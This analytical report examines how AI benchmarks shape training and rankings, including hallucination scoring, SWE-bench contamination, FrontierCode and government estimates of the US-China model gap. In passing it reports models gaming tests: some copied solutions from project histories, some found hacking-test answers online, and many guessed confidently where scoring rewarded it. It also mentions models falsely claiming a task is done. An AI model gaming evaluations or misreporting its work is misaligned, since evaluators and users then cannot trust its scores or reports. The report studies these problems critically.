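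Arena has become a large business. It sells detailed evaluations, based on its users' feedback, to the developers it ranks and to other companies. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) put this service's annualised revenue at $30 million in January, and *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it had reached $100 million by June 2026. In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion.

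Arena launched an Alignment Index alongside its new funding. The index ranks models by how often they do things users did not ask for, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely say they have finished a task. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the first edition, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report. Arena said in its announcement that the world needed a neutral third party for this work. Arena sells services to the companies it ranks, which gives it a commercial reason to keep offering private tests, which large developers value, though this does not make its rankings wrong.

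## How scoring rules shape what models are trained to do

Benchmarks usually influence a model for months before it is finished and the lab decides which scores to advertise, because developers use them to choose what to train on and which versions to keep. Outsiders seldom see these choices, and the evidence is much better for some of these influences than for others.

### From a score to a training run

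The most direct way to raise a score is to train on material that resembles the test. Cohere's experiment with Arena questions showed how much this can help, but not that labs do it. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt, 2024) provides better evidence of what labs do. It compares language models released before and after November 2023. Among models trained with similar amounts of computation, the newer ones did better on MMLU and on a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on tasks of these kinds, and the newer models' advantage largely disappeared. Most likely, the newer models had already been trained more on such tasks. A lab can do this without cheating, by adding multiple-choice questions to its training data that are not from the test.

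Scores also shape models through reinforcement learning. A program can check millions of times whether code runs or a calculation is correct, but it cannot check whether a research plan is wise. Many benchmarks use the same automatic checks, so abilities that are easy to score are also easy to train. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, an analysis by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that progress had sped up on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, which labs have explicitly targeted. It found no comparable speed-up on another test, WeirdML V2, but had only about a year of earlier data for that test. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found a similar unevenness in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design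 new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

One would expect these patterns if automatic rewards drive progress, but the patterns don't isolate the effect of benchmarks. Labs would train models to write code even if nobody published coding scores, because customers pay for it.

Labs also use scores to choose between candidate models, as they can with private tests on Chatbot Arena. A lab that keeps the highest-scoring of ten versions also keeps the behaviors that produced the score, including any that nobody intended. Researchers have documented the private tests well, but they can only infer how much the scores affected the final choice.

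The evidence is thinnest for targets that managers set for staff or promise to investors. OpenAI acknowledges in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that benchmark results inform its decisions about releasing models. It also pays close attention to the numbers it publishes. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) used archived copies of the announcement of GPT-6 Astra to show that OpenAI cut the model's stated hallucination rate from 4.2 to 2 percent within hours of its launch in September 2026. OpenAI also cut the rate for the preceding model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2 to 9.4 percent, so the new model's rate went from about a third of the old one's to about a fifth. OpenAI explained the changes as fixes that gave its best estimate of the models' performance, which may well be true. Governments can add to the pressure by making state support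 depend on scores, as South Korea does with computing power. But there is little testimony from inside AI labs to compare with what Espeland and Sauder heard at law schools.

### Why guessing pays

Scoring rules reward bad behaviour most clearly on questions that a model cannot answer. Language models often respond to these with plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

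"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces hallucinations first to pretraining. Suppose a set of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, is sorted into valid and invalid by the probability the model assigns to each. If a share e of the statements is missorted, the model's own output must contain errors at a rate of at least about 2e. (The exact bound subtracts two terms, which are small when there are many more possible errors than valid answers and the model's probabilities are well calibrated.) Facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, are hard to sort. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

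Later training ought to teach the model to admit ignorance. Most benchmarks discourage this, because they give one point for a correct answer and zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right scores p points on average by answering and none by abstaining, so answering gives the higher expected score even when p is 0.01.

Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting t/(1−t) points for each error, where t is a confidence threshold that the test's instructions state openly. The expected score from answering becomes

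p − (1−p) · t/(1−t) = (p−t)/(1−t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.5 an error costs one point, and with t = 0.9 it costs nine.

Suppose two models take a 100-question test, and each can answer 60 questions correctly without guessing. The first responds "I don't know" to the other 40. The second guesses and gets one in four right, so it ends with 70 correct answers and 30 errors.

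| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 60 | −20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 60 | −200 |

An ordinary leaderboard doesn't penalize errors, so a model that guesses on 40 questions and gets 10 right scores ten points higher than one that leaves them blank. Because only a quarter of the guesses are right, the guessing model would score lower if each error lost more than a third of a point.

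"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, on which "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer with invented facts. Special tests for hallucination already exist, but a lab that did well on one of them while doing worse on nine well-known benchmarks would look worse overall. The paper therefore proposes that the well-known benchmarks penalize wrong answers, as some exams for humans have done, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. It also proposes that each benchmark state how confident a model should be before answering, so that the model can adjust. Otherwise, a model's score would depend partly on whether its usual level of caution happened to suit the size of the penalty.

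The algebra is correct, but it only proves how a test-taker should behave to get the highest score. It doesn't show that benchmarks have turned language models into such test-takers, and the paper reports no experiment in which a lab changed its grading and then measured how the model changed. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) suggests a rival explanation. It points out that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and argues that the models labs train to imitate these raters inherit the preference and reward it during reinforcement learning. If this is the main cause, new penalties in benchmarks would do little unless labs also changed the rewards they train with.

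Guesses would do less harm if readers could recognise them. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged in 24.7 percent of their wrong answers and 11.1 percent of their right ones. The wording did little to distinguish wrong answers from right ones, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some questions left out information needed to answer them, such as which of several things the user meant. Models attempted 471 answers to these questions, and only 27 pointed out the gap or stated an assumption.

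### How often leading models guess

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark that does penalise errors. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* consists of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is Kalai's rule with a threshold of 0.5. The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", defined as

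wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

Correct answers do not enter into it. The rate therefore measures how often a model guesses wrongly on questions that it fails to answer correctly, and it can be high even for a model that makes few errors overall. In October and November 2026, leading models differed enormously:

| Model | Effort setting | Guess rate |
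|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | high | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | high | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | maximum | 59% |

The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra dates from its release in November. At that time, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) also ranked it second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

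An earlier version of that model, Claude Fable 5.1, ranked first in October if wrong answers are not penalized, but Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first if each one loses a point. Claude had the highest accuracy, 68 percent, but a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22 percent of the questions wrongly. Gemini had the highest net score, 54. Together with its guess rate, this implies that it got about 59 percent right and only 5 percent wrong.

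The company's overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, includes both accuracy on this test and the avoidance of hallucinations instead of using either rule alone. The fifth version gave accuracy a weight of 10 percent and the avoidance of hallucinations 5 percent (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If the second component is 100 minus the guess rate, the abstaining model in the example above would earn 6 + 5 = 11 index points and the guessing one 7 + 0 = 7, so blind guessing would lower a model's score even though accuracy counts double. However, the index also includes a version of Humanity's Last Exam, which in its original form gave no credit for abstaining.

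These results show that current models can avoid frequent guessing, since Google's models avoid most of it and still know a great deal. They are much weaker evidence of what the labs intended. Google may have rewarded its models for abstaining, or the models may be better at telling what they know for some other reason. A model can also have a low rate without knowing much. Artificial Analysis reported that the lowest rate on the list in early September, 1 percent, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Such a model can achieve that rate by declining nearly everything it does not know. The rates also don't reflect a fixed approach at each company. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, Anthropic led because its models seldom guessed, while OpenAI and xAI ranked where they did because of their accuracy. A year later, Anthropic's models led in accuracy and guessed often. OpenAI's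 own researchers had by then explained why guessing is rewarded, yet its newest model still guessed on more than half of the questions it could not answer correctly. OpenAI may have deliberately favored accuracy, or it may have tried to reduce guessing and failed.

### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

In programming, benchmarks have shaped the competition between labs more visibly. SWE-bench, released in 2023, is built from repairs that programmers had already made to 12 open-source projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the repair. It has to change the code so that hidden tests that previously failed now pass and nothing else breaks. Some of these tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers check 1,699 of them, with three engineers reviewing each task. The 500 that passed became SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and OpenAI's *Introducing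 SWE-bench Verified* reported that the company's GPT-4o model could solve about a third of them.

SWE-bench Verified soon became one of the tests that labs "love to list in their model releases" (Willison, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, 2026). The highest score reached 74.9 percent in 2025 and 80.9 percent six months later. OpenAI then withdrew its support for the test, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes two problems.

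First, many of the remaining tasks were broken. Engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. In one, the hidden tests required a function called get_annotation, which the instructions never mentioned. In another, the tests covered three separate bugs, but the instructions mentioned only one. About 82 tasks were faulty, or 16 percent of the whole benchmark, so a competent model with no inside knowledge might score no higher than about 84 percent, not far above the record.

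Second, the models had prior knowledge of some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning referred to a later version of the software that included the required feature. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. GPT-5 was given the official solution and up to 15 turns to draw out what the other model remembered, while another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. For some tasks, each of the three models could reproduce the original fix or details of the task description word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given little more than a task's number.

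This is strong evidence of contamination, but not of any lab deliberately training on the test. The projects are public and programmers discuss them widely, so the material would end up in most large collections of code. OpenAI also didn't measure how much contamination raised scores, so its conclusion that gains "increasingly reflect" exposure to the benchmark goes somewhat beyond its data. It had a commercial reason to retire the test, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the record. But it was also criticising a benchmark it had helped build and exposing its own model's contamination. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

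OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and the best score on it rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew that recommendation too, having estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. If that estimate is right, the broken tasks that the best model passed made up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some broken tasks had tests so lax that incomplete work could pass, while others required details that a model could only have guessed or remembered. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

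### FrontierCode and the maintainer's standard

Even a fair test of this kind would reward code only for working. Maintainers of a software project want more from a contribution, because they have to look after the code afterwards. In June 2026 the coding company Cognition introduced a benchmark that uses maintainers' judgement as the standard. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each, and defined what they would accept.

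Each task's criteria include "blockers", which cover faults that would make a maintainer reject a solution outright. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other solution earns a weighted sum of all the criteria it meets, including style and readability. Some of the checks address known weaknesses of older tests. For instance, when a model chooses a different function name from the reference solution, a language model adapts the tests to fit. Another check runs the tests the model wrote for its fix on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. The scoring also limits how much unrelated code a solution may change.

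One task shows how far this departs from SWE-bench. It asks for a new function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the rest the old way. The output is identical, so an ordinary test would accept the code. But if somebody later changed where the function sends warnings, the first line would go to the new place and the rest to the old one, and the maintainer had made this a reason to reject the code.

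Version 2.0, released in October 2026, has 43 percent more blockers and puts new weight on thoroughness. If the instructions mention a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a similar piece of code nearby, the model should find and repair both. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), every model scored lower than on the previous version:

| Model | Score on version 1.1 (%) | Points lost | Score on version 2.0 (%) |
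|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 9.1 | 45.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 10.5 | 42.8 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 26.1 | 23.9 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 19.0 | 28.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 21.2 | 26.3 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 22.7 | 24.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 26.5 | 17.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9 | 24.6 | 19.3 |

Cognition trains coding models, so it has a stake in the results. But SWE-2, evidently the successor to its SWE-1.6, fell from third place to sixth, which is evidence against the suspicion that Cognition designed the new version of the benchmark to favor its own models.

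If scores influence training, labs now have a reason to reward maintainable code. That reason became stronger on the day of the release, when Artificial Analysis gave FrontierCode 2.0 a weight of 15 percent in its index, as much as any other single test. It is not yet known whether labs have changed their training in response. They cannot simply train on the tasks, because Cognition keeps them secret. Held-out tests have become more common because they prevent this. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) gave them more weight in its index "to prevent gaming", and by late October 60 percent of the index rested on secret questions or answers. But outsiders can't check secret tests. OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro because it could read the tasks. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit that judged 15 to 24 percent of the Pro tasks unsolvable.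 Nobody outside Cognition can audit FrontierCode in this way without the company's help, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* gives that version the label "Not enough info".

### Do rankings survive on new tests?

Benchmark rankings can remain informative despite heavy pressure to raise scores. By 2019, researchers had been tuning image-recognition programs against the same ImageNet test images for years. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed, and gains on the old images corresponded to even larger gains on the new ones. The researchers concluded that the new images were probably a little harder and that years of competition on one test had done surprisingly little damage.

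Moritz Hardt and Olawale Salaudeen built ImageNot, a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately very different in content. When they retrained the main ImageNet model designs on it, the designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt argues from such results that a benchmark can be a poor measure of absolute ability and still a good way to compare methods.

Some recent evidence on language models suggests the same. Artificial Analysis reports that models' net scores on the published and secret questions in AA-Omniscience correlate at 0.991 across 86 models, with an average difference of 0.2 points. If some labs had trained heavily on the published questions, their models should have done noticeably better on those than on the secret ones. The two versions of FrontierCode also rank the eight models in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean the same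 order), though the versions share a designer and a method.

There is also good evidence that models' abilities have grown along with their scores, though models may be weaker at judgement than at coding. METR measures the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how many hours they take a skilled human. That length was about one hour in March 2025 and had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on new and harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, where training for an automatic check would help least.

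The ImageNet results only partly carry over to today's language models. ImageNet competitors mostly trained on the same images, so a better score had to come from a better method. Today's labs choose their own training data and keep it secret. Hardt's study with Dominguez-Olmedo and Dorner found that apparent differences between language models can come from how much each was trained on a type of task. A ranking is therefore most trustworthy when all the models have had similar training, which outsiders usually cannot verify.

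The score gap between models is also much less stable than their ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 was 10.4 points ahead of the Chinese model Kimi K3 on FrontierCode 1.1 and 27.8 points ahead on version 2.0. Only the tasks and the marking criteria had changed.

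## Measuring the gap between American and Chinese models

Claude Opus 5.5's lead over Kimi K3 nearly tripled between two versions of the same coding test. Yet politicians and newspapers in the United States and China often treat the gap between the two countries' AI as one number.

### What governments use the number for

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Three days later the Chinese government released its Global AI Governance Action Plan, which calls AI a potential "international public good". China's domestic plans are more openly competitive. In 2017 its State Council set a goal of making China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets a target of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents, smart devices and similar applications by 2027.

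People use estimates of the American lead over China in AI to argue about export controls, subsidies and regulation, and they can use almost any estimate to argue for almost any policy. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China wrote that the assumed six-month American lead "no longer holds" in critical areas, above all cybersecurity. They recommended building an American alternative to cheap Chinese models and penalising companies that copy American models' abilities. A week later Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gave a possible Chinese lag of up to nine months and listed export controls among the pressures on Chinese labs. Supporters of such measures can therefore cite a small gap as a reason to toughen them or a large gap as a sign that they work. Similarly, opponents of safety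 rules can argue that the lead is too small to risk, and supporters can answer that a lead of several months leaves time for testing.

A report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put China 3 to 12 months behind the United States. For software, the report relied partly on SWE-bench Pro, the faulty test that OpenAI stopped recommending in July. It recommended that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, according to the translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). The Chinese editors who introduced the translation wrote that the report raised security threats to lobby the American state into suppressing China.

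### How CAISI turns test scores into months

The best-documented official estimate comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards agency. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had examined by then. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about 8 months behind the best publicly released American models.

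CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains: cyber (hacking), software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Each domain counts equally, and so does each benchmark within a domain. To combine the results, CAISI borrowed item response theory from educational testing, where it serves to compare students who answered questions of different difficulty. Every model has an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

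p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A program then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the recorded successes and failures. The formula is the same as Arena's, except that a task replaces the opposing model.

The odds of success, p/(1−p), are e^(θ−δ). When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out of the ratio of their odds, so that ratio is the same on every task. CAISI converts θ to a points scale on which each 200 points triple the odds. GPT-5.5 scored 1260, 460 points more than DeepSeek V4's 800, so its odds are 3^(460/200), or about 12.5, times DeepSeek V4's. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5's odds are 12.5 to 1, so it should succeed about 93 percent of the time. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves one time in ten, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 58 percent of the time.

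CAISI converts the gap from points to months by finding an American model of equal ability and checking when it came out. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly 8 months earlier. If the American frontier rose about 460 points in those 8 months, or about 57 points a month, then DeepSeek's margin of error of 28 points either way equals only about half a month.

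The choice of tests matters much more. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, V4 scored about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about 2 months old. Baack and colleagues found that American and Chinese labs alike choose which benchmarks to report in their launch announcements.

A lag measured in months also depends on how fast the leader improves, so it can shrink while the difference in ability stays the same. If American labs had gained those 460 points in four months instead of eight, a Chinese model just as far behind in ability would have lagged by four months.

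### Three tests carry most of the gap

CAISI's scores for the two models show how uneven the gap is:

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 (%) | DeepSeek V4 (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 32 | 39 |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 81 | 74 | 7 |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78 | 44 | 34 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79 | 74 | 5 |
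| Natural sciences | GPQA Diamond | 96 | 90 | 6 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | 46 | 33 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 97 | 3 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 96 | 0 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 96 | 3 |

Both models score above 95 percent on the mathematics problems, which come from competitions for school pupils. Scores that high leave little room for a lead, so we can't tell from them whether the two models are equally good at harder mathematics.

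DeepSeek V4 did much worse on three tests: CTF-Archive-Diamond (285 difficult hacking puzzles), ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning puzzles) and PortBench (rewriting a program in another programming language). The average gap across all nine tests is 14 points. It rises to 20 when each domain counts equally, as in CAISI's weighting, because the three mathematics tests share one domain while the hacking puzzles and ARC-AGI-2 each have their own. These domain weights give CTF-Archive-Diamond, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench half the total weight, and the three tests account for nearly nine tenths of the 20-point gap.

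This is only a rough guide, because CAISI fits its statistical model to individual tasks and its chart of the lag draws on 16 benchmarks. CAISI also ran only some of the hacking puzzles on DeepSeek V4 and estimated its score from those, so the largest gap in the table is one of the less certain ones.

PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set are secret, held-out tests. In software engineering, the gap is 7 points on the public SWE-bench Verified and 34 on PortBench. The gap is probably larger on PortBench because that test separates strong models from weaker ones better, and the secrecy may have little to do with it. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, scored 73 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 41 percent on PortBench, a slightly larger drop than DeepSeek's. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 79 to 60. Contamination of SWE-bench Verified is common, but the larger gap on PortBench doesn't by itself show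 that DeepSeek trained on the public test.

An older evaluation gives another way to check the 8 months. In a December report, CAISI (2025) had compared Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with GPT-5. Four of its tests reappear in the DeepSeek report, and on all four DeepSeek V4 scored higher than GPT-5 had:

| Benchmark | GPT-5, December report (%) | DeepSeek V4, May report (%) |
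|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 63.0 | 74 |
| GPQA | 86.9 | 90 |
| SMT 2025 | 91.8 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 91.9 | 97 |

CAISI may have changed its settings between the two reports, which would make these scores hard to compare. If it did not, DeepSeek V4 must have done worse than GPT-5 on some of the other tests, since the two came out level overall. The 8-month finding then depends heavily on whether hacking, abstract puzzles and rewriting programs deserve so much weight. They might well deserve it for a government worried about cyberattacks, but that is a judgment about what matters, much like the World Bank's decision about which costs of regulation to count.

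### Objections to the method, and CAISI's answers

PortBench invites distrust because it is secret and CAISI wrote it. DeepSeek's engineers cannot look for faults in it the way OpenAI's engineers did with SWE-bench Verified. CAISI says it committed to its set of tests beforehand and "did not select benchmarks on the basis of results". Committing in advance is the right kind of safeguard against what the World Bank's officials did for China, but it would be stronger if CAISI published a dated list of tests before each evaluation.

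Even an evaluator that commits to its tests months in advance can choose ones it expects to favour one side. CAISI had already reported in December that Kimi K2 Thinking was behind older American models on multi-step hacking and software tasks, so it could have had a fair idea of which models such tests would favour. The commitment alone can't rule out that CAISI chose its tests for this reason, but nothing suggests that it did, and these are also the tasks that customers and security agencies care about most.

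CAISI's cost comparison is open to a different complaint, which is that it doesn't show how much a company would save by switching from GPT-5.5 to DeepSeek V4. CAISI looked for an American model that neither did significantly worse than DeepSeek V4 on public benchmarks nor cost significantly more per token, and only GPT-5.4 mini met both conditions. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, even though CAISI had picked the American model closest to it in price. The results ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. These averages cover only tasks that both models solved, so they leave out money spent on failures.

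The most political objection is that CAISI, which evaluates the models, is part of the US government, and the United States is competing with China in AI. When the Commerce Department set up CAISI in its present form in June 2025, its tasks included assessing the AI systems of "adversaries" and the state of international competition. The department also keeps the Entity List of foreign organisations subject to export restrictions, which includes the Chinese lab Z.ai under its older name, Zhipu. CAISI also tests Chinese models for how closely they follow the Chinese government's positions.

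CAISI has conducted its capability tests better than this might suggest. It ran DeepSeek V4 with the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced the company's own GPQA Diamond result to check that a faulty set-up wasn't lowering the model's scores. For a later Chinese model, it used the developer's own mathematics prompt; scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. CAISI also reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved tasks in a hacking test by finding the answers online three times, that OpenAI's o3 had done so once, and that no Chinese model had. One would expect an evaluator that is trying to measure capability to make errors in both directions and report results that embarrass either side. However, a test suite can favor one side without anyone cheating, and CAISI's suite has changed since May.

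### GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and a changing suite

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Three weeks later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) described it as probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. It was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Going by release dates, GLM-5.2 was about six months behind the American models in general ability and four months behind in hacking.

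The test scores show less progress than the comparison with May's 8-month gap suggests. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 have eight tests in common in CAISI's table, and on seven of them they scored within about two points of each other. GLM-5.2 was slightly behind on PortBench and clearly ahead only on the hacking puzzles, with 39 percent against DeepSeek's estimated 32.

Meanwhile, CAISI had changed the suite. It added ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University in which a model tries to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, and left abstract reasoning out of the table. Without abstract reasoning, DeepSeek V4's average gap to GPT-5.5 would have been about 17 points instead of 20. GLM-5.2's average gap on the new set is 13. So part of the apparent catching up comes from the change in tests, and much of the rest comes from a smaller gap in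 hacking. CAISI gave no reason in its table for the omission, and one cannot infer a political motive from a change that makes the Chinese model look better.

Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. CAISI replied that the model scored well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench, CAISI's own uncontaminated software test.

When Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July, it published results on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. On these results, Kimi K3 looks clearly ahead, nearly tied or clearly behind, depending on which American model it is compared with.

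CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3 together within a week of its release, but only for hacking. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported results from a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models and step 11 for GLM-5.2. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent but never ran its own code on the target, the most serious kind of attack. The best American models did so in about 20 of the 41 tasks.

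The two institutes did not convert these results into a gap in months. That was sensible, because Kimi K3's aggregate score is based on ExploitBench alone. ExploitBench scores are also less exact than their margins of error suggest. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent in CAISI's July report, with a margin of error of 0.9 points, and 24 percent in the joint report two weeks later.

For these hacking tests, the evaluators switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full capabilities. The public versions of those models refuse some of the same tasks, while Kimi K3 never refused in a way that kept it from completing a task. The gap is therefore smaller for an attacker without special access than the difference in scores.

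### Other institutes' estimates

Epoch AI also uses item response theory, but applies it to whole benchmarks from its own collection instead of single tasks. It found, using the resulting index, that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The average is close to CAISI's figure of 8 months.

Single estimates of the lag are less exact than they look. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, scored 144.6 on Epoch's index, with an uncertainty range of 141 to 147.2. The bottom of that range matches OpenAI's o3-mini from January 2025, and the top is close to xAI's Grok 4 from July. The lag could therefore be anywhere from about five to ten months, even without counting the uncertainty in the American scores.

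Epoch AI also publishes a figure of four months since January 2026 for the gap between open-weight and closed models, regardless of country. People can easily mistake it for the gap between American and Chinese models. The two comparisons overlap because most leading Chinese models have open weights, but they would diverge if an American lab released a strong open model or a Chinese lab kept its best one closed.

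Estimates for hacking differ even for the same model. UK AISI found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on short tasks but only with the older Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks, which puts it 4 months behind on the first measure and 7 on the second. Estimates for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, disagree more sharply. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model can build complete attacks on its own, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could five months earlier. The House committees cited this finding when they declared that the six-month assumption no longer held. But *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for Epoch, puts the same model 6 to 7 months behind on an index of several hacking tests. The committees relied on a comparison with one American model on one important task, made by staff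 at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai.

| Source | Model | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | General | 7 on average |
| DeepSeek's chosen tests | DeepSeek V4 | General | about 2 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 | General | about 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | about 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | about 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

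### Why percentages make the gap look small

Several well-known comparisons use percentages instead of months. According to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) judged that the gap had "effectively closed". In March the best American model led by 2.7 percent.

The previous year's edition made this comparison with Chatbot Arena ratings. If the 2.7 percent is also a difference between such ratings, it means little as a percentage, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If the leading model is rated 1500, a 2.7 percent gap is about 40 points, and the leading model would win about 56 percent of the votes against the Chinese model. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.6 percent without changing that win rate. The same calculation puts DeepSeek V4 37 percent behind GPT-5.5 on CAISI's scale, which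 is just as meaningless. The 56 percent win rate does measure which answers Arena's users prefer, but not whether a model can break into a network.

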